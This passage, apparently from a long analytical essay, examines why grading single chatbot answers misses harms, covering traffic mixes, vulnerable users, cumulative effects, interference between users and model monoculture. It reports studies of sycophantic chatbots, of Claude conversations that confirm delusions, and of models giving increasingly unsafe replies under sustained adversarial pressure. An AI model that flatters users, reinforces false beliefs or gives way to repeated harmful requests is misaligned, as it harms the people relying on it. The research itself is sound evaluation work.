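| 50 / 50, as in a balanced test | 0.550% | 0.440% |
| 90 / 10 | 0.190% | 0.152% |
| 70 / 30 | 0.370% | 0.296% |

The new model is a fifth better in every row. The paradox appeared only because the first comparison measured each model's rate on a different mix of users and tasks.

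The formula requires test cases for every group in the traffic, the same group definitions in the tests and the traffic data, and up-to-date shares for each group. A developer who assumed that advice was still 10% of conversations would predict a failure rate of 0.152% for the new model, about half the true figure. If the release itself changes the mix, the developer can't use shares from old traffic and has to forecast them or measure them in a limited release.

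Reweighting also requires test prompts within each group to cause failures about as often as real prompts do, which is harder to achieve. It cannot correct for tests that are deliberately difficult, such as OpenAI's. Using smaller groups can help, for instance by separating routine questions about a medicine from questions about an overdose, but each group then has fewer test cases.

Precision is a problem even with two groups. If the test cases are independent, the standard error of the standardized rate is

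$$\sqrt{\sum_g \frac{w_g^2 \, p_g (1-p_g)}{n_g}}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of test cases in group $g$. At the 70/30 mix, an evaluator with 10,000 prompts gets the smallest standard error by using about 57% of them for advice, nearly twice its share of the traffic. Even so, with 10,000 separate prompts for each model, the standard error of the difference between the models is about 0.07 percentage points. The true difference is 0.074, so the test could easily miss it.

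Yu and colleagues calculated terms of this sum by multiplying benchmark failure rates by the prevalence of each kind of request in WildChat. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (82.6%) and requests involving violence or extremism (84.7%). But sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat queries, while violence or extremism made up 0.79%. These figures imply 10.3 failures per 1,000 queries for sexual content and 1.2 for violence or extremism.

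The figures from Yu and colleagues show larger gaps between categories of harm than between systems with similar scores, although they describe this as a gap between systems. The gaps between systems are still important. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus refused 84.7% and 84.4% of all harmful requests in the benchmark, but the four categories in the calculation add up to about 11.6 failures per 1,000 queries for Sonnet and 20.0 for Opus, mainly because Opus refused fewer requests for sexual content.

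Reweighting can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3 8B refused only 70.9% of requests overall, but its total for the four categories is 13.7 per 1,000, well below Opus's. These totals ignore severity and leave out the benchmark's other categories, and WildChat's users are not a representative sample.

### The same answer for different users

A deployment's traffic is a mix of users as well as tasks, and the same answer to the same question can be safe for some people and dangerous for others. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for advice on health and personal finance.

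They used posts on the forum site Reddit to create 48 questions that anyone might ask, such as how to lose weight without a gym or whether to invest a small inheritance. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability, with details such as income, debts, health and family. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing these profiles. A fourth model, OpenAI's o3, then graded each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular user whose profile it could read. The average scores were:

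| Advice and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

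Without a profile, the answers score close to 5, which means "safe". The same answers score about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, they are slightly safer than the grader assumed.

In one case, the invented user was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer to the question about losing weight recommended a calorie deficit, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in someone recovering from an eating disorder. Only at the end did the answer advise people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional.

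A second case is less convincing. A delivery driver with credit card debt asks about an inheritance, and the answer suggests putting it in a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues count this as harmful because the debt costs more than the savings earn. But the next step in the same answer is to pay off high-interest debt.

The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's grades against those of human experts. The instructions for grading with a profile also allowed o3 to take off a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability. Even if o3 had taken off the full point every time, the gap of 1.8 to 2.2 points for highly vulnerable users would only shrink to roughly 0.8 to 1.2 points.

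Real users often say something about themselves, so in a second experiment Kempermann and colleagues included up to five facts from the user's profile in the question. With the five facts that professionals considered most relevant, the gap for highly vulnerable users in finance shrank from between 1.7 and 1.9 points to between 0.7 and 0.9. In health it fell from 2.2 to 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 2.1 to 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Disclosure therefore removed about half of the gap or more in finance, though the researchers call its effect minimal. The results were similar with the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention, which were mostly the same ones.

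A shift in who uses a chatbot can therefore make its deployment less safe even if the model, the questions and the answers stay the same. Suppose that 60% of the people who ask GPT-5 for health advice have low vulnerability, 30% medium and 10% high. The average score would be about 4.9. If the shares changed to 30%, 30% and 40%, it would fall to 4.2. A grader without the user profiles would report 5.1 both times. To detect the change, the evaluator has to treat vulnerable users as separate groups in the standardization formula, with their own test scores and shares of the traffic.

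### Gains that hide losses

A combined score can also hide a decline when the mix stays the same. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models to show less gender bias and tested whether their other biases changed. They used questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark. A typical question describes a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which is the bad teacher. In half of the questions, the text contains the answer. The rest are ambiguous, and the correct choice is that there isn't enough information to tell.

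On the two halves combined, all three models improved on every characteristic tested, including age, religion and disability. The separate results for questions about physical appearance were very different:

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | +6.5 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
| Answer in the text | +25.1 | +20.3 | +8.8 |
| Ambiguous | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

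After the training, the models more often picked a person based on appearance when nothing in the text justified the choice. Llama also got worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0 points).

This is closer to ordinary averaging than to Simpson's paradox, the term Paraschou and colleagues use. Accuracy rose in one half and fell in the other, whereas Simpson's paradox would require both halves to move against the total. But the result still depends on the mix, and BBQ's designers chose an even split. If more than about 59% of the questions about appearance were ambiguous, Llama's overall accuracy would fall. The threshold is about 70% for Mistral and about 78% for Qwen. In real use, people may well ask for judgments about others without giving enough information to support them.

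The experiment used small models, and both the training and the test used BBQ questions in a similar format, so the size of the losses may not carry over to other systems. The losses were easy to find because BBQ labels every question as ambiguous or not. Real conversations have no such labels, and an evaluator could divide them in many ways, such as by language, topic, the user's age or time of day. Pearl shows that each further division can reverse the previous result, so it is better to choose the groups in advance, based on what makes a failure more likely or more harmful, than to try many divisions and keep the most striking result. If some groups then have too few test cases, a multilevel model can estimate their failure rates partly from similar groups. The evaluator can then weight each group's rate by its share of the traffic, which is called poststratification.

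## Effects that build up in one user over time

A long series of chatbot answers can harm a user even if each answer is acceptable on its own. The additive model leaves out this harm because its third assumption is that the harm of a conversation does not depend on the user's other conversations.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and avoids prohibited content, so a grader would pass it. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same account of events, learns which explanations the person accepts and tailors its reassurance to match. The person may gradually find it harder to consider any other explanation.

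Repetition alone may make an answer seem more credible. An assistant with a memory can also carry a mistaken assumption about the user from one session into the next. As users come to rely on the assistant, they may question its advice less. Each answer also influences the next request. A user who has just read that a friend behaved badly may ask how to confront the friend rather than whether the friend meant any harm. The same processes can help people, for instance by building a student's confidence, and a later answer can undo the damage from an earlier one.

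Li and colleagues use the term trajectory neglect for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. They argue that safety work neglects these harms because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, identifiable incidents and single outputs. Gradual harms are harder to notice and to attribute. If a user becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be the cause, or the user may have turned to it out of loneliness. They warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. Sampling whole conversations does not help if the grader labels only the final answer.

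This position paper uses its example as an illustration, not as evidence that such sequences are common. It takes a list of mechanisms to test from research on social media, without assuming that chatbots have the same effects. It also cites a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the kind of chatbot people used had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly.

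Long studies are also expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues reply that the evidence should be proportionate to the product, so a tool for one isolated task needs much less study than a permanent personal adviser.

### How quickly small effects fade

Whether small effects add up depends on how long each one lasts. Let $x_t$ be the accumulated effect on a user after $t$ weeks, such as a change in how much they trust their friends, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). Each week of use adds a push $d$, and a share $r$ of the existing effect persists:

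$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t + d$$

Starting from zero, the effect after $t$ weeks is $d(1-r^t)/(1-r)$, which levels off at $d/(1-r)$. If nothing fades, $r = 1$ and the effect grows by $d$ every week without limit. With a weekly push of 0.02 standard deviations:

| Share that persists each week | After 4 weeks | After 52 weeks | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.069 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
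| 0.99 | 0.079 | 0.81 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 1.04 | No limit |

The weekly push is the same in every row, but after a year the largest effect is 26 times the smallest. An evaluator who added up the 52 pushes would get 1.04 for every row, which is far too high if most of the effect fades. If the evaluator instead graded each conversation separately and passed them all, they would record no harm. Small pushes can also have little total effect. In an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions by only about one percentage point.

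Persistence therefore has to be measured, and a short trial of continuous use is a poor way to do it. After four weeks, the effects for $r = 0.9$ and $r = 1$ differ by only 0.011 standard deviations. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.045, four times that difference. Stopping the exposure and measuring people again later is more informative. Eight weeks after the last conversation, 43% of the effect should remain if $r = 0.9$, but less than 0.5% if $r = 0.5$.

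The model also has a constant push, but the push would vary if the user's requests depended on earlier answers. Suppose the weekly push is $0.02 + 0.05x_t$, so it grows with the existing effect. With $r = 0.9$, the effect then levels off at 0.4 instead of 0.2. If the coefficient 0.05 were 0.1 or more, the effect would never level off. The push can also shrink over time if the user tires of the chatbot.

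### Trials lasting days or weeks

A single conversation can change what people do. In a trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes reported following its advice, though it did not improve their well-being. Longer trials show how such effects change with repeated use.

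*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and personal ("relationship-seeking") and others cold and formal. People rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only about 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, users' sadness when conversations ended increased by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. A test limited to the first session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the warm versions and missed users' growing attachment to them.

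Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, so the sadness may not have built up steadily. The trial also found no effect of the chatbot's warmth on emotional or social health.

A companion trial provides some evidence about whether these effects fade. Its 1,506 participants had one conversation with a chatbot and answered questions a month later. By then, talking to a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on their desire for AI companionship, whereas using one regularly for a month raised that desire by about 6 points compared with using a cold one. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so the comparison between the trials is only suggestive.

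Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied chatbots that affirm whatever the user believes. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none. Users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent as much time with other people.

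Users also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though the software erased the chat history after every conversation. Effects can therefore build up even when the model has no memory, because the user remembers earlier conversations.

The sycophantic chatbot also made people more inclined to turn to it for advice instead of friends and family. This shift appeared early and persisted. In the simple model, an effect that levels off so soon has a low $r$ and would fade quickly once people stopped using the chatbot. But the shift could also be a lasting change that happened all at once. Only a follow-up after people stop using the chatbot could distinguish the two.

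The 0.20 difference in social satisfaction is very unlikely to keep growing at the same rate. If it had built up evenly, that rate would take it past three standard deviations within a year. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question where the difference would level off. The average effect in ordinary use may also be smaller, because they chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery was likely to do the most harm.

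Giving a chatbot memory of earlier conversations had few effects on users in two studies. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. They felt closer to the chatbot, reported more intimate conversations and became more willing to follow its advice, with each measure rising by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations per session. Giving the chatbot summaries of earlier conversations mostly did not change these trends, though the number of personal details people disclosed grew somewhat faster. Kirk and colleagues also found few effects of memory. The five-day trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, however, so some of the increase may have come from answering the same questions every day.

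### Help with practice and performance without it

Accumulated effects are easier to measure in education, because an exam without the chatbot shows what the student has retained. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students. It took place in about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey in the fall of 2023, with four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practiced mathematics with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of solutions, and a control group had no AI. Compared with the control group:

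| Version | Grades in practice with AI | Grades on a later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No detectable deficit |

An evaluator who graded GPT Base on how well it helped with each problem would have rated it a success. Students who used AI were also too optimistic about what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a crutch. Each solution it supplied was useful at the time but took away a chance to practice.

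The GPT Tutor result shows that changing the prompts can prevent most of this harm. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the result does not show that students learned more with the tutor than without it.

Later trials have found both gains and losses. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, people with access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test taken without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practice empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and their skills improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

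Liu and colleagues found in trials with 1,222 people that AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

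These differences plausibly depend on whether the user or the assistant does the thinking. Liu and colleagues found losses mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the gains were mainly among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they lost access to it. But people chose how to use the assistant, and stronger students may be more likely to ask for explanations. The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor does not have this problem, because students were randomly assigned to one version or the other.

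Few of these trials retested people after a delay, and none followed them for months. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports immediate successes from a trial of an AI mathematics tutor in British classrooms, but says that only a longer study could show whether they last. Fan concludes that the evidence does not support a claim in either direction about whole populations, because the trials are small and records of ordinary chatbot use do not show what people can do without the chatbot.

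### Disempowerment in real conversations

Records of ordinary use show how often conversations have features that could harm a user over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude on its consumer website during one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

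A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from "none" to "severe", after a smaller model had removed irrelevant ones such as purely technical requests. Anthropic gives the following rates for severe cases:

| Type of potential | Example of a severe case | Rate |
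|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | The user relies on the AI for moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% about software development. The grades are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

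In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when the transcript contained signs that the user had acted against their own values or judgment, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

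A developer who trained a model to maximize such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people prefer. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it rated highest barely changed how many answers were disempowering.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Risky subjects such as relationships became more common over the same period, but this cannot explain the whole trend, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, though the rise took several months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving feedback.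 Better models may also have led to fewer complaints about basic errors, which would make other kinds of conversations a larger share of the ratings. The researchers could not determine which explanation was right.

For privacy reasons, they could analyze only single transcripts, not follow a user across conversations. They argue that repeated disempowerment compounds, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect those beliefs, but they cannot test this with their data. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts. Seeing whether such remarks are becoming more frequent requires a series of sessions.

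A rate per conversation is not enough to work out how many people are at risk. Suppose every user has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, the average user has 0.4 conversations a year with severe potential for reality distortion. If these conversations are spread randomly across users, about a third of all users have at least one in a year. If only one user in 1,000 has them, each of those users has about 400 a year, which is more than one a day.

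The study also measured mostly potential harm. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, since people who later regret following the advice may never return to say so. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying users instead of single messages.

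### Long conversations under pressure

Model behavior can also get worse within a single conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that most groups of conversations with potential for reality distortion escalated, with the user building on each confirmation from the model. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) reports an experiment on much longer conversations in which the user keeps pursuing a harmful request.

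They tested three models whose weights are public: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. A second copy of each model played the user and kept pressing for an answer to one of two harmful requests, while an automated grader, Llama Guard, labeled every reply as safe or unsafe. The share of safe replies, across the six combinations of model and request, was:

| Reply | Share of safe replies |
|---|---|
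| 1st | 85% to 100% |
| 6th | 38% to 61% |
| 51st | 15% to 44% |

All three models would have done fairly well on a test that ended after one reply. In the worst combination, the 51st reply was unsafe in 85% of the conversations, so at least 85% of them contained an unsafe reply.

As the conversations went on, the model's replies continued to get worse even though the grader labeled more of the simulated user's messages as safe, so increasingly harmful messages do not fully explain the decline. Earlier concessions may have made further ones more likely because they remained in the text that the model reads before each reply. But a message that looks harmless can still serve a harmful aim, and the hostile context may have influenced the grader.

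Salmani and Lewis present the results as a proof of concept. They tested two requests on three fairly small models and used one automated grader, so they cannot show how common the decline is. They also cannot separate the effect of conversation length from that of repeated pressure, so the results do not imply that a long, friendly conversation becomes unsafe in the same way.

Single replies can also be misleading in tests of AI tutors. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for tutoring in mathematics, physics and chemistry, found that rates of pedagogical harm across 11 models averaged 17.7% in single turns and 77.8% over several turns. Evaluators can detect declines like these by running longer test conversations and grading every reply, without following real users.

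## Effects that arise between users and between AI agents

The additive model's fourth assumption is that the harm of a conversation does not depend on what other people or AI agents do. It fails when people compete for the same jobs, act on the same mistaken advice or fill the same inbox. It also fails when AI agents respond to one another. Grading more conversations does not reveal this harm, because no single transcript contains it.

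### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem, which statisticians call interference. A vaccinated person is less likely to infect others, so a vaccine can protect people who never receive it. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) traces the idea to Ronald Ross, who in 1916 distinguished between events whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected and events whose frequency does not.

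Measuring interference takes at least two populations. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs in each of two towns, and that employers in each town have time for 100 interviews. In town A, half of the applicants use a chatbot to write their applications. In town B, nobody does. With invented numbers:

| | Users in A | Non-users in A | Everyone in A | Everyone in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an interview | 14% | 6% | 10% | 10% |

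Halloran and Claudio Struchiner set out study designs in 1991 that separate several effects of an exposure. In this example they are:

- The direct effect compares users with non-users in the same town: 14% − 6% = +8 points.
- The indirect effect compares non-users in A with people in B: 6% − 10% = −4 points.
- The total effect compares users in A with people in B: 14% − 10% = +4 points.
- The overall effect compares everyone in A with everyone in B: 10% − 10% = 0.

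The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. A trial that gave the chatbot to a random half of the applicants in town A would measure a gain of 8 points. Yet the town as a whole gains nothing, because non-users would otherwise have gotten all of the users' extra interviews.

The direct effect can also understate an intervention's benefit. Halloran describes a reanalysis of a cholera vaccine trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, with an eligible population of 121,982 women and children. Researchers grouped their households into 700 neighborhoods, most with vaccination coverage between 20% and 80%. The direct effect shrank as coverage rose and was no longer statistically significant at high coverage. But the indirect and overall effects grew with the difference in coverage, because unvaccinated people had become safer too. The direct effect alone would therefore have made the vaccine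 look least effective in high-coverage neighborhoods, where it did the most good.

Indirect effects are hard to estimate precisely because the comparison is between groups. In a trial in Senegal, 20 villages received either an influenza vaccine or a polio vaccine for their children. In the first year, the estimated indirect protection against seasonal influenza was 15.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from −22.0% to 41.3%. In the second year, the vaccine matched the circulating strains, and the estimate for the same subtype was 56.4%, with an interval from 39.0% to 68.9%.

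Interference also complicates the definition of an effect. A person would otherwise have two possible outcomes, one with the exposure and one without, but when the outcome also depends on everyone else's exposure, each person in a group of 10 has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes. Michael Hudgens and Halloran made the problem manageable in 2008 by averaging over all the ways to distribute the exposure at a given level of coverage. They also assumed partial interference, where people affect only others in their own group.

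Partial interference is a better assumption for villages than for chatbots. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) point out that one model update can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live. They distinguish personal exposure, which comes from using AI, from ambient exposure, which comes from living among people and institutions that use it. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot has ambient exposure if their insurer uses AI to decide claims.

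In the US survey that Parikh and colleagues analyze, 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Unlike town B, the other 43% are not an unexposed comparison group, and they don't appear in a developer's chat logs. It is therefore hard to find or create groups whose exposure really differs; one way is to randomize whole schools or workplaces.

### Errors that many users share

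Mistakes that many people make independently tend to cancel out, but if those people all rely on one model, they may err in the same direction.

Suppose people ask a chatbot what their used cars are worth. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the error in each answer, and $c$ the correlation between the errors that any two users receive. The sum of $N$ errors has variance $Ns^2 + N(N-1)cs^2$. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

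$$\frac{s^2\,[1+(N-1)c]}{N}$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $c s^2$ and not zero. If $s$ is 10% of the car's value, the standard deviation of the average error is:

| Correlation between users' errors | 100 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

A test that grades one answer at a time gives the same result for every row, but the effects on the market differ. If the errors are independent, some sellers ask too much and others too little, so the average price stays about right. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average price is typically off by about 3%, however many people use the chatbot.

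Correlation also changes who bears the harm. Suppose ten employers each use a model that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all ten employers reject the same qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If the employers all use the same model and it always makes the same decision about the same person, all ten reject the same 20% of qualified applicants. In both cases, each qualified applicant receives two wrongful rejections on average, so adding up a fixed harm per rejection gives the same total.

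*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) calls this algorithmic monoculture and distinguishes it from technological monoculture, in which many organizations depend on one component and all stop working when it fails, as in recent disruptions at Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike. Individual incentives can encourage both. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that relying on the same algorithmic advice can benefit each decision maker while leaving society worse off.

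A shared model can still be the better choice if it is accurate enough. With $s$ = 2% and perfectly correlated errors, the average error is typically 2%, below the 3.2% in the table. A shared mistake may also be easier to notice, and a single update can correct it for everyone. To compare the options, the developer needs an estimate of $c$. Accuracy tests do not provide one unless they also record whether users in different situations, asking in their own words, receive errors in the same direction.

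### Small shifts in a whole population

An effect too small to notice in any one person can still put many people in a dangerous range. If a trait such as loneliness follows a bell curve, 2.28% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average. If a chatbot made everyone lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations, 2.87% would be above the same threshold. That is an increase of about a quarter, or roughly 600,000 more people in a population of 100 million. Above three standard deviations, the share would rise from 0.135% to 0.187%, an increase of 38%.

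Even a slightly larger shift could matter a great deal. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference of 0.20 standard deviations in social satisfaction for sycophantic chatbots. If a whole population's social satisfaction fell by that much, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the old average would rise from 2.28% to 3.59%.

In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued for thinking about disease this way. He separated the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate of disease. If everyone in a population has the same exposure, comparing sick people with healthy people cannot identify it as a cause. The comparison finds only the traits that make some people more susceptible. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives the example of a population in which everyone has smoked the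 same amount. Smoking would explain none of the differences in who got lung cancer, even if it caused nearly every case.

Rose gave the example of soft drinking water, which may harm health. Everyone in Scotland has soft water, so a study within Scotland could not have detected the possible effect, which became visible only in comparisons with other regions. AI may present the same problem. If AI-written summaries appear at the top of everyone's search results, comparing people within one country will reveal little about the summaries' effects.

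There is some evidence that the share of people at the extremes of a population changes with the average. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, describe an analysis by Rose and colleagues of 52 centers in 32 countries, where the average level of several cardiovascular risk factors correlated strongly with the share of people at extreme levels. *Public mental health from an international perspective* reports that, in the same data, average alcohol consumption only 15 ml a week lower was associated with considerably less problem drinking. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because heavy drinkers raise the average. Penman and Johnson also doubt that shifting the whole population is the best way to reduce obesity.

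The calculation for loneliness assumed that the chatbot affects everyone equally. Suppose instead that it has no effect on 95% of people and makes the other 5% lonelier by two standard deviations. The average shift is still 0.1 standard deviations, but about 4.7% of people now exceed the threshold, rather than 2.87%.

The best remedy depends on how the harm is distributed. If everyone shifts slightly, a small change in how the model treats all users may prevent more harm than a safeguard for the most vulnerable. If most of the harm falls on a small group, protecting that group can be more efficient, as *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes about disease prevention. Evaluators therefore have to measure how the changes are distributed as well as their average.

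### Acceptable work that overloads reviewers

Harm can also come from volume. An AI-assisted research paper may be accurate, honest and worth reading, and still take up time that reviewers would have spent on other papers.

The harm from an additional paper depends on how busy the reviewers already are. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a paper spends in the system is proportional to

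$$\frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}$$

If reviewers can handle 100 papers a week, a 19% increase in weekly submissions, from 80 to 95, quadruples the average time from submission to completed review. In the additive model, the harm from each paper doesn't depend on how many are submitted, and a good paper does no harm.

The average paper may also get worse as the volume grows. Burtch cites a study of a major academic journal by Gartenberg and colleagues, who argue that pressure to publish may lead researchers to use AI to write more, but less well and on a narrower range of topics. But crowding would occur even if every paper were as good as before, so a test of the model's writing could not detect it.

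### When people's work becomes more alike

A group of people who use the same model may also produce less varied work, even if each person's work improves. In an influential early study, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who received story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative but that were also more similar to one another.

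Later work suggests that the effect depends on what people ask the model to do. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors in one of three ways. Some had no AI. Others received ideas from it, and a third group thought of their own metaphors and used AI only to help explain them. The researchers converted each metaphor to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its similarity to the average of the others. Higher numbers mean less variety:

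| Writers | No AI | AI helped explain | AI supplied ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.457 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.451 |

AI-supplied ideas made writers' metaphors more alike, but AI help with explaining the metaphors had no detectable effect on how similar they were. When the researchers included the explanations in the comparison, the work of the group that had help with explaining was more alike too, because their wording had converged even though their ideas had stayed diverse. Separate raters judged individual work more creative when AI had supplied the ideas, so writers have a reason to choose the method that makes their work less varied overall.

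Burtch found a similar division between wording and ideas in software. The study covers 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a task. One sign of convergence is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers have long favored 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42. Its share had grown by about 0.3 percentage points a month before the release of ChatGPT and grew by about 1.2 points a month afterward. (The paper's text gives 0.92 points, which is the change in the monthly growth and not the new growth.)

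To measure similarity more generally, Burtch compared submissions within each contest by the literal text of their code and by embeddings intended to capture their approach to the problem. In a check on artificial programs, the embeddings grouped programs that used the same method under different variable names, while the text measure grouped programs with the same naming style.

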